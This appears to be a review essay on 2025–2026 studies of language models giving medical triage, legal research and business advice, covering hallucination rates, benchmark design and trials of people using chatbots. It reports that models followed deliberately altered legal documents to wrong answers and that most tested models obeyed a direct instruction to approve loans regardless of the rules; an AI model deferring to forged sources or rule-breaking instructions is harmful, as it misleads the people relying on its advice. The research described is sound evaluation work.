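In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the basic variant of each of the 60 vignettes to six models newer than the one behind ChatGPT Health, using four formats. The models were GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One format used the original prompt, and another removed only its instructions about how to answer. The other two presented the same facts as a patient might write them and asked for either a free-text answer or a single letter. Two language models converted the free-text answers into letters.

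The table shows how many answers counted as "emergency department now" for the four emergency vignettes. Where the two judges disagreed, it gives both counts.

| | Original prompt | Original wording, free text | Patient's wording, free text | Patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
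| Asthma, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |
| Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | 82% | 81% | 79% | 84% |

Most of the answers behind the 50% were sensible, although the figure looks like a replication of the original headline. Every answer that the judges marked as under-triage told the patient to get care the same day. The scale has no level between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the judges put these answers under C. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. One physician reviewed only two of the answers to the symptoms-only emergencies, and considered both safe and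 C the appropriate level. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that part of the dispute is about the correct answer to the asthma case.

On the same four vignettes, the rate of missed emergencies was 52% for ChatGPT Health across all the variants, 25% (one answer out of four) in the basic variant, and 17% to 50% for the newer models, depending on the format. Because the results vary this much, none of these figures should be quoted as the rate at which AI misses emergencies. Still, the original study found a real weakness. In the basic variant of the asthma vignette with measurements, ChatGPT Health answered C, while the six newer models answered D every time they received the same prompt.

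The models' advice can also change with the answer format, which matters more to anyone who builds a product on them. In a separate experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote their own asthma case and ran it 25 times per format, changing only the form of the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in none of the 25 where it had to choose a letter. GPT-5.2 went from 25 to 4 and Gemini 3 Flash from 25 to 6, while two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. A company could have seen Gemini 3.1 Pro give correct advice in conversation, then put it behind a form with four choices and missed the emergency. With the original study's vignettes written in a patient's words, requiring a letter instead made the advice more urgent, so no format is safest for every case.

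On the original ketoacidosis prompts without measurements, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all eight variants that lacked a relative's reassuring remark, but in only one of the eight that included one. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16. ChatGPT Health had also been robust to these remarks in clear-cut cases, so a firm cannot assume that one model's robustness carries over to another.

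Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it, because each format produced a new answer. They also scored only the first reply. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% of the answers asked the patient a question. The researchers suggest scripting the patient's replies in advance, so that a test could score the advice a model gives after receiving them. A script would still supply facts that a real patient might leave out. An Oxford experiment with lay users examined this problem directly.

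### Tests of models from later in 2026

OpenAI's HealthBench Professional scores free-text answers to medical tasks. According to OpenAI's description, reproduced on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, the company chose tasks that were difficult for its recent models, and in about a third of them physicians were trying to make a model fail. Doctors from the relevant specialty answered every task, with web access and no time limit. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* gives their score as 43.7, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59 for a version of ChatGPT made for clinicians. The software firm Vellum lists 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 56.6 for Claude Fable 5.1.

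These scores suggest that leading models now write better answers to such tasks than specialists do, by the benchmark's standard. But GPT-5.4 graded the doctors' answers, and it may favour answers that resemble an OpenAI model's. LLM Reference, another site that tracks benchmarks, warns that OpenAI and Anthropic score the test differently, so small gaps between their models mean little.

A test called NOHARM, built by physicians and computer scientists from Stanford, Harvard's hospitals and the University of California, San Francisco, measures the potential harm of models' medical advice. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, report that a panel of 29 physicians set the standard for 100 clinical cases. Advice from the best model, GPT-5.5, could have caused severe harm 8.9% of the time, compared with 24.5% for the worst,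 Llama 4 Maverick. With only 100 cases, the best model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 4% to 16%. Potential harm does not always lead to injury, since a doctor or patient may notice the error. But even a 4% rate would be too high to let such a model act on its advice without review.

A model with a high error rate could still be useful if it could identify which cases to hand over. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 models that give a probability for each level of urgency instead of writing an answer, so no judge has to interpret free text. The best results were modest, at 72.1% correct on 233 synthetic cases and 56.1% agreement with an existing triage algorithm on 10,000 real ones. The models were better at picking out emergencies early, from the main complaint, risk factors and a few warning signs. Given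 one emergency and one other case, the best model assigned the higher probability of an emergency to the actual emergency 87% of the time. With a permitted error of 5%, it could decide for about half of the users whether they had an emergency, and leave the rest to further questions. Bontrup recommends using such models to shorten an assessment, with an error limit chosen for each setting, and advises against replacing the triage software with them.

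## Tests of models on legal, financial and other professional questions

Unlike a medical diagnosis, the correct answer to a legal question can differ from one state to another, and a new ruling can change it. Anyone testing legal advice therefore has to specify a place and a date before marking an answer, and some questions have no settled answer even then. A judgment may also state a rule clearly but no longer be valid because a higher court has overruled it. Search software can easily miss this because it mostly looks for documents whose wording resembles the question, and an overruled judgment can match as closely as a valid one.

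Errors about real cases are especially hard to catch. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender gives the example of asking Westlaw's and LexisNexis's AI tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The answer sounds reasonable but cites a case that does not support it. Software that only checks whether a case exists would pass this answer, so somebody has to read the judgment, which makes legal tests slow and expensive to mark.

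### Research tools that cite their sources

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. From late 2023 both companies sold research tools that combine a language model with retrieval, and promoted retrieval as a remedy for hallucination. A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), an earlier study found that GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 58% of questions about federal court cases.

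In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested the companies' claims. They registered 202 questions in advance, so that they could not later keep only the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on jurisdiction or date, and 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 had a false premise. One was a request for a case establishing that a pedestrian who blocks the sun from somebody's solar panels can be guilty of theft.

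The researchers put the questions to the tools between March and May 2024. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, missed the point of the question or gave no source.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
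|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | just over 1 in 6 | nearly half |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI only because it left most questions without a complete answer. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. But the complete answers from the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

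Magesh and colleagues suggest that Westlaw's tool did worse than Lexis+ AI partly because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words against 219. Length probably explains less than half of the gap. If Lexis+ AI wrote answers as long as Westlaw's and kept the same error rate per word, about 31% of its complete answers would contain a hallucination, compared with Westlaw's actual 44%.

Many of the errors were about what a court had decided. Westlaw's tool attributed a rule to the US Supreme Court, which had held the opposite. It also reported that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited the case in which the state's supreme court had struck it down.

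Vendors sometimes use "hallucination" more narrowly. LexisNexis promised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which is true if it means only that each link leads to a real document. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to reserve the word for invented cases and statutes, while another applied it to any plausible but false answer. The broader definition is more useful to lawyers, who need a case to exist and to support their argument, but markers need more judgment to apply it. When a fourth marker independently checked 48 answers, the new verdict matched the original 85% of the time.

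Another objection is that the results are old. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study does not cover LexisNexis's Protégé or Westlaw's CoCounsel, both released in 2025. This is fair, because the rates of 17% to 33% describe products as they stood in spring 2024. People still quote those rates in the present tense, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* did in June 2026.

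### Newer measurements of legal retrieval

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested newer features of Westlaw and Lexis+ AI, including Protégé, that survey the law of all fifty states. The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits. The answer key came from a survey that government lawyers take more than six months to compile.

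Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, and they made opposite mistakes. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions in the answer key, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong, so an employer who relied on it would worry about many laws that do not exist. Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the provisions, which would lead an employer to overlook many real laws.

Westlaw's tool was at a disadvantage because it accepts only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the background. The answer key was also unreliable. It listed ten states that let unemployed people keep their benefits while they start a business. STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers had built, found nine of these and five more that the government lawyers had missed. Correcting such omissions raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. Afane and colleagues rechecked only STARA's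 errors, so the commercial tools' scores may also be too low. But STARA led by at least 19 percentage points even before the correction, when all three tools were scored against the same key.

Retrieval systems can also perform very differently on a new set of questions. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight experimental systems on EU data-protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence did not support, and most faulty answers contained only one. The best system overall paired GPT-5 with a keyword search and had a rate of 8% on the civil code. On new questions written by an outside lawyer, its rate rose to 34%, and a system built on the older GPT-4 did best. Most of the increase came from claims that lacked support rather than ones that contradicted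 the evidence. Even so, a firm that chose a system based on the first set of questions could have found that it did much worse on its own clients' questions.

In the lawyer's questions on data protection, Das and colleagues also found that all six systems they retested hallucinated more often on questions with a false premise than on general ones. One false-premise question in the original set asked how the law requires companies to file their assessments in a public registry, which it does not require. Magesh and colleagues, however, had found the commercial tools most accurate on false-premise questions, so the weakness seems to depend on the system. It matters most for people without a lawyer, who often start from a popular misconception. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, the most likely and most worrying outcome is that the model accepts the mistake and builds on it.

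A second model can check citations, but it raises many false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted errors into 1,300 legal excerpts and asked five models to find them. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were right, was only 55.0%. This implies that about 41% of its warnings were right, so a lawyer following them up would check more good citations than bad ones.

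### Choosing an answer and writing one

Most of these tests cover American or European law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for Colombia, which has probably received much less attention from model developers. Law students and lawyers wrote 1,042 questions in ten areas of law, and specialists reviewed them. Of these questions, 305 were multiple-choice, 682 called for a short written answer, and 55 called for a full legal analysis. Fifteen models answered without internet access or documents.

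On multiple-choice questions, accuracy ranged from 57.7% for Cohere's Command R to 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models did best on labour and tax law, with averages of 81% and 80%, and worst on procedural and administrative law, with 71%. On questions needing written answers, no model scored above 0.451 out of 1 for factual correctness.

This score is not the share of answers that were right. Two language models compared the claims in each answer with those in an expert's answer, using the formula

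> score = 0.75 × *m*/(*m* + (*a* + *o*)/2) + 0.25 × similarity of meaning

where *m* is the number of matching claims, *a* the number the model added and *o* the number it omitted. Suppose the expert makes three points, and the model makes two of them and adds four true points of its own. The fraction is 2/(2 + 5/2), or 0.44. If the similarity is 0.8, the answer scores 0.53, although nothing in it is false. The highest score of 0.451 is therefore compatible with many good answers.

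A legal expert who reviewed a sample of the answers blind considered 41.8% of them useful to a practising lawyer. This figure combines strong and weak models, so the best ones presumably did better.

The clearest failures were in the citations. On 350 of the questions, the models cited 5,140 numbered laws or rulings. Another language-model judge found that 53.2% of the citations were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real source that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to something that does not exist. Checking only for invented sources would therefore have missed nearly all the bad citations. The share of correct citations ranged from 23.1% for a model from Nvidia to 90.3% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was also the judge, but human markers found that it graded its own answers more harshly than those of most other models.

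The type of source also affects the error rate. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), models hallucinated 66.9% of their references to precedents and 14.8% of their references to statutes. In the Colombian test, models were better at explaining the difference between two legal concepts than at naming the judge who wrote a ruling. Theory predicts this, because a model cannot work out an arbitrary fact it has seldom seen. Both results are reasons to give a model the sources rather than rely on its memory. In the Japanese study, adding the text of the law to the prompt consistently reduced hallucination.

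A layperson cannot easily tell good answers from bad ones. Manrique and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between how directly an answer addressed the question and how correct it was. Asking several models would not have solved the problem. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, six percentage points below the best single model, much as in the medical tests.

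Multiple-choice scores predicted which models would write better answers, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but they were less useful for choosing between strong models. GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model GLM 5.2 scored 85.9% and 85.6% on multiple choice, but their written answers scored 0.451 and 0.389. A firm can use a multiple-choice test to eliminate weak models, but it needs to read written answers before choosing among the rest.

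### False documents and emotional appeals

When a model relies on sources it is given, its advice can be no better than those documents. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, generated 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Seven models answered from memory, then with the correct documents, and then with versions the researchers had altered to suggest a wrong answer. The models also answered medical examination questions under the same conditions. Guessing would score 25%.

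| Model | EU law: memory | Correct documents | Altered documents | Medicine: memory | Correct documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 89.7% | 18.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 86.4% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 11.9% |

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models trust authoritative-looking text too much, especially in law. The evidence that models are especially weak in law is thin, since five of the seven also fell below 20% in medicine. It is also unclear how a model should have known that a document was false, because the prompt allowed it to disregard misleading material but it had no other copy to check. A lawyer given a skilfully forged statute might well make the same mistake.

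Altering a fifth of the passages reduced the accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller model, on EU law from 88.4% to 35.7%. This is a practical danger even though few firms have forged statutes in their files, because many have outdated ones, and a model that follows whatever it receives will follow those too.

The same study varied the format of older, public legal questions. Relabelling or reordering the options changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's average of 87.3% by only about four points. But the model got 65.4% right when given the options without the question, and its accuracy fell to 51.8% when none of the listed answers was right. Multiple-choice scores in law therefore have the same weaknesses as those in medicine. The seven models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

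Emotional appeals had much less effect than false documents. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, nine cases about loans, emergency triage and grade appeals. In one, the rules required a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant had 672. Some prompts added a vivid story of hardship, and others a neutral passage of similar length. A third version raised the score to 700, which should have reversed the decision.

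Across more than 14,000 answers, the stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.4. The result held when the researchers removed the instruction to ignore irrelevant material. In a side study of five immigration cases, the shift was 0.8 points. Chun and Elkins contrast these results with the much larger effects other researchers have found in people, but did not test people themselves. However, seven of the eight models obeyed a direct instruction to approve the case regardless of the rules.

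An expert system would have done at least as well on these cases. A one-line rule that rejects scores below 680 ignores every story and responds to every change in the score. The models responded correctly to changed facts in 82% of checks. Most of the failures came from two grade appeals that required judging whether the documents were good enough, which would also have been harder to write rules for. Chun and Elkins deliberately left out relevant facts, such as a lost job, that real hardship stories often contain. The experiment is good evidence that a sad story alone will not sway a model when clear thresholds decide the case.

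### Business and financial decisions

Business questions seldom have clear thresholds or a single right answer. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) asked 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management to write 413 tasks based on cases from their own careers. Each task came with a checklist of five to ten things that a good answer should do. Two experts marked every answer without knowing which model had written it. A model was counted as solving a task if its answer met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 for quality.

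Claude Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%, and Mistral Large, the weakest of the six models, solved 18.4%. The models generally scored lowest on reasoning, and GPT-5.5 did relatively worse in finance than in the other three fields. Experts also answered 33 of the tasks they had set, and their answers passed 92.4% of the time.

The design probably exaggerates the gap between experts and models. The experts had to rewrite each task or its checklist, about 30 times on average, until a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist. The people who wrote the human answers also wrote the checklists. On the quality scale, which was the same for every task, the human answers averaged 4.33 and Fable 5's averaged 4.14. Most of the gap therefore comes from points that the task's author considered essential. Some of these must reflect knowledge that comes only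 from experience, but others may be personal preferences. The markers also often disagreed about quality, with a correlation of only 0.29 between the two scores for an answer.

Marking took about five hours per task, so many researchers use a language model instead. Arnal and colleagues list PRBench, a test of high-stakes professional reasoning, among the benchmarks in which a language model marks answers against a set rubric. When they tried automatic marking with DeepSeek v4-Pro, it ranked the six models in the same order as the experts did but overrated the best and underrated the worst. In the Colombian study, the language-model judge also ranked the models much as the human markers did, but it considered only 8.8% of the answers useful, while the human markers considered 41.8% useful. Automatic marking seems good enough to compare models, but not to decide whether one meets a professional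 standard.

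## Experiments with people who take the advice

Most of the tests described so far ended when the model gave its answer. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, for example, put every relevant fact into one message and scored the reply. A real user has to decide what to tell the model and what to do with its answer. Suppose patients mention the decisive facts 70% of the time, the model is then right 95% of the time, and patients follow a right answer 60% of the time. Only 40% of patients (0.7 × 0.95 × 0.6) would then reach the right decision by following the model. A perfect model would raise this to 42%, but if patients always mentioned the decisive facts, it would rise to 57% with the original model.

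Users can also correct a model's mistakes. They can therefore be either more accurate or less accurate than the model alone, so researchers have to test people and model together.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 UK adults, run between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

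Each participant played the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind the choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

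| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users, which implies that a little under half of the control group named one. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. Participants overall chose correctly about 43% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and all the groups tended to underestimate how urgent their condition was.

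People in the trial who used a language model chose the wrong care about as often as people who didn't, so the trial shows that the models failed to help with this decision, not that they made it worse. Some of the models' advice was still dangerous. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, the study's lead doctor, warns patients that asking a language model about their symptoms "can be dangerous".

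Comparing the models' average of 94.9% when working alone with 34.5% also exaggerates how much accuracy was lost when people used them. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that lists half a dozen has a much better chance of including a right one. The course of action allows a fairer comparison, because participants and models both had to choose exactly one. The models alone averaged 56.3% on this task, about 13 points above the participants, although for Llama 3 the difference between the model and its users could be due to chance.

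### Where the right answers went missing

Bean and colleagues checked which conditions the models mentioned in the conversations. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 94.9% of cases when they were given the full scenario. At most 34.5% of users then included one in their final answer. By this measure, the share of cases with a relevant condition fell by about 26 percentage points during the conversation and by at least another 34 after it.

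To explain the first loss, the researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out facts that the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of these. One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ nothing about where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model wrote at length about a minor detail, such as the words "Saudi Arabia". Another model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to a participant in Britain.

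Two participants described the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but the messages differed in an important way, because a sudden onset is the classic sign of such a bleed. The advice to lie down was still dangerous, since the other symptoms also fit meningitis. A doctor would have asked how the headache began, and so would a program that worked through its own questions, as MYCIN did.

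The second loss occurred because users could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were on the list. Choosing from the suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so users' judgement added very little.

### Why examinations and simulated patients did not predict this

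Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 questions from the MedQA licensing examination about the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually passed, but their scores were almost unrelated to how well people did with the same model on the same condition. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users were right. An examination question already contains the relevant symptoms, described in medical language. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the resulting difference between tests and consultations the "preformulation gap", and argues that scores on prepared cases cannot support claims about how well a model can interview a patient.

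Many developers use simulated patients instead, because they are cheap and can hold a conversation. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations and told it to use lay language and not to invent symptoms. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, both well above the results for people. Their choices were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

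Besides being too optimistic, the simulation was not much help in showing developers which scenarios cause people trouble. When simulated patients chose the right care 10 percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, people did so only two or three points more often. For naming conditions, there was no relation between the simulated patients' results and people's. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they give developers no reason to replace human participants with a second model.

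### Newer models and models that ask questions

All three models in the experiment were out of date when the results appeared in February 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether the people using them will do better too. Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat with a model from 2026. The closest may be *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, a completed trial in China by Huazhong University of Science and Technology. It compares the decisions people make using a language model with their own first guesses and with the decisions of people using an ordinary search engine.

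More is known about the first loss, in which users leave out facts. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app, who described their own symptoms, to five versions of a symptom checker between June 2025 and April 2026. All five used Gemini 2.0 Flash. One mostly let the user lead the conversation, while the other four drew out more information through follow-up questions or longer conversations.

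The researchers counted a program as accurate if its first five suggestions included the diagnosis that the user later reported receiving from a health professional. The four interviewing versions were 28% more accurate on average than the user-led one. Accuracy differed little between using the standard questions taught in medical training (78%) and letting the program choose its own (72%). Asking questions therefore seems to recover much of what users leave out, even with a fairly old model. Breda and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, write that all the major consumer chatbots still let the user lead.

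The evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because only 1,228 of them reported a diagnosis. The experiment also ended with the program's list of diagnoses and did not record whether people chose the right care. Breda and colleagues attribute the drop in the Oxford experiment largely to incomplete or garbled information from users. But the Oxford counts suggest that more correct answers were lost after the model had given them than before, and a better interview might not prevent that.

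Another Google experiment did ask participants what they thought of the advice. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions designed to prepare people for a doctor's appointment. The study was offered to 5,960 American adults. People who used the specialised versions were more likely to feel prepared and satisfied, and independent clinicians rated their conversations as more comprehensive. The clinicians rated both kinds of chatbot about equally safe. But satisfaction is weak evidence of better decisions. In the Oxford experiment, people who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had chosen no better care and had named fewer relevant conditions.

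### Doctors with an assistant

Early experiments with doctors had disappointing results, even though doctors should be better placed than patients to use a model's advice. Bean and colleagues cite a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning*, as showing that language models did not improve physicians' clinical reasoning. They also cite another 2024 experiment, in which doctors with a model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Both experiments used models that have long been superseded.

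In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found a clearer benefit. They built CORA, an assistant that answers questions by searching dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and shows the passages it used. They ran it on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model, because a clinic could keep such a model on its own computers and keep the version fixed. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and decided whether to change their own answer.

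Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over the 736 decisions. Thirty-seven of the physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The published counts also show how the result depended on who was right at first:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
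| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Two of these rows measure how well people use advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong adopted correct advice, here in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%). Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right rejected wrong advice, here in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%). Ideally, both would be 100%. Someone who copied every answer would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who ignored the assistant would score the reverse.

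The physicians corrected 110 errors and abandoned 23 right answers. In 17 of those 23 cases, the physician relied on wrong advice from CORA. In the other six, CORA had agreed with the right answer, so people sometimes change their minds for reasons unrelated to bad advice.

Although Chanda and colleagues emphasise false reliance, the physicians lost more by ignoring good advice. They rejected CORA's right answer in 61 cases where they had been wrong. If they had copied CORA every time, they would have scored 87.5%, and if they had always known whose answer to trust, 94.0%. Copying is still not a safe policy, because it would have turned all 48 of the right answers in the second row into errors, and multiple-choice questions do not measure how much each error would harm a patient.

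The experiment had no randomised control group, so the physicians might have improved simply because they considered each question twice, as Chanda and colleagues acknowledge. This is probably not the main explanation, because the physicians corrected none of their 44 errors when CORA was wrong as well. A second look should have fixed a few of those, though the questions may have been unusually hard and the wrong advice may have led some physicians away from the right answer. Without a control group, we also can't tell whether a textbook or an ordinary search would have helped as much.

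The questions also favoured CORA, because the researchers used only the 45.5% of the original collection for which its search had found enough material. The study involved no patients, whereas researchers in Kenyan clinics have looked at what happened to patients afterwards.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

The physicians' reliance on CORA depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one of its citations supported its answer.

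| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians resisted nearly all of the wrong advice when the citations looked irrelevant, but when a citation looked supportive, they gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Taking citations seriously was reasonable, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians who rated the citations saw support, and on 65.8% of the others. A physician who trusts answers that look well supported will usually be right, but will have little protection in the few cases where the support is misleading. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the risk comes from passages that discuss the right disease or drug but do not establish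 the answer.

The cells with wrong advice are very small. The 95% interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%, so resistance to wrong advice with apparent support could be much lower or higher. The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and a physician who already found the wrong answer plausible might have been more inclined both to see support for it and to switch to it. The table is good evidence that seeing support and switching go together, but showing that citations cause false reliance would require attaching different citations to the same wrong answer.

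### Law students with research tools

In legal work, researchers can measure speed and writing quality as well as whether answers are correct. In an early trial, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly gave law students GPT-4 for some realistic tasks. With GPT-4, the students worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

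Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, repeated the idea with two newer tools. One was o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. The other was the 2024 version of Vincent AI, a legal research product that retrieves sources for its answers. The 127 participants were law students in their later years, and each task came with one of the tools or with no AI. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) gives detailed results from the working paper:

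| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, where it improved (four of six tasks) | baseline | 8% to 15% higher | 10% to 28% higher |
| Time, where it fell (five of six tasks) | baseline | 14% to 37% less | 12% to 28% less |
| Hallucinations in the finished work | about as many as with Vincent AI | 3 | 11 |

The students' work improved mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, and mainly on tasks for lawsuits. Neither tool improved their work on a non-disclosure agreement. With o1-preview, the students also produced better legal analysis on three of the six tasks.

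The working paper reported productivity gains of up to 140%, and the published article reports significant gains of 50% to 130%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the separate figures for quality and time. If productivity means quality per hour, work that is 28% better and takes 28% less time is a gain of 78% (1.28/0.72). The highest figures probably depend on how the researchers averaged the results, so the separate figures are easier to use.

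There were few hallucinations, 11 with o1-preview and 3 with Vincent AI. If each student did all six tasks and the tools were evenly spread, students used each tool on about 254 pieces of work. The rate was then roughly one hallucination per 23 pieces with o1-preview and one per 85 with Vincent AI. If the two tools were equally prone to hallucination, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. A real difference is plausible, since Vincent AI had sources to work from, but this trial does not firmly establish it.

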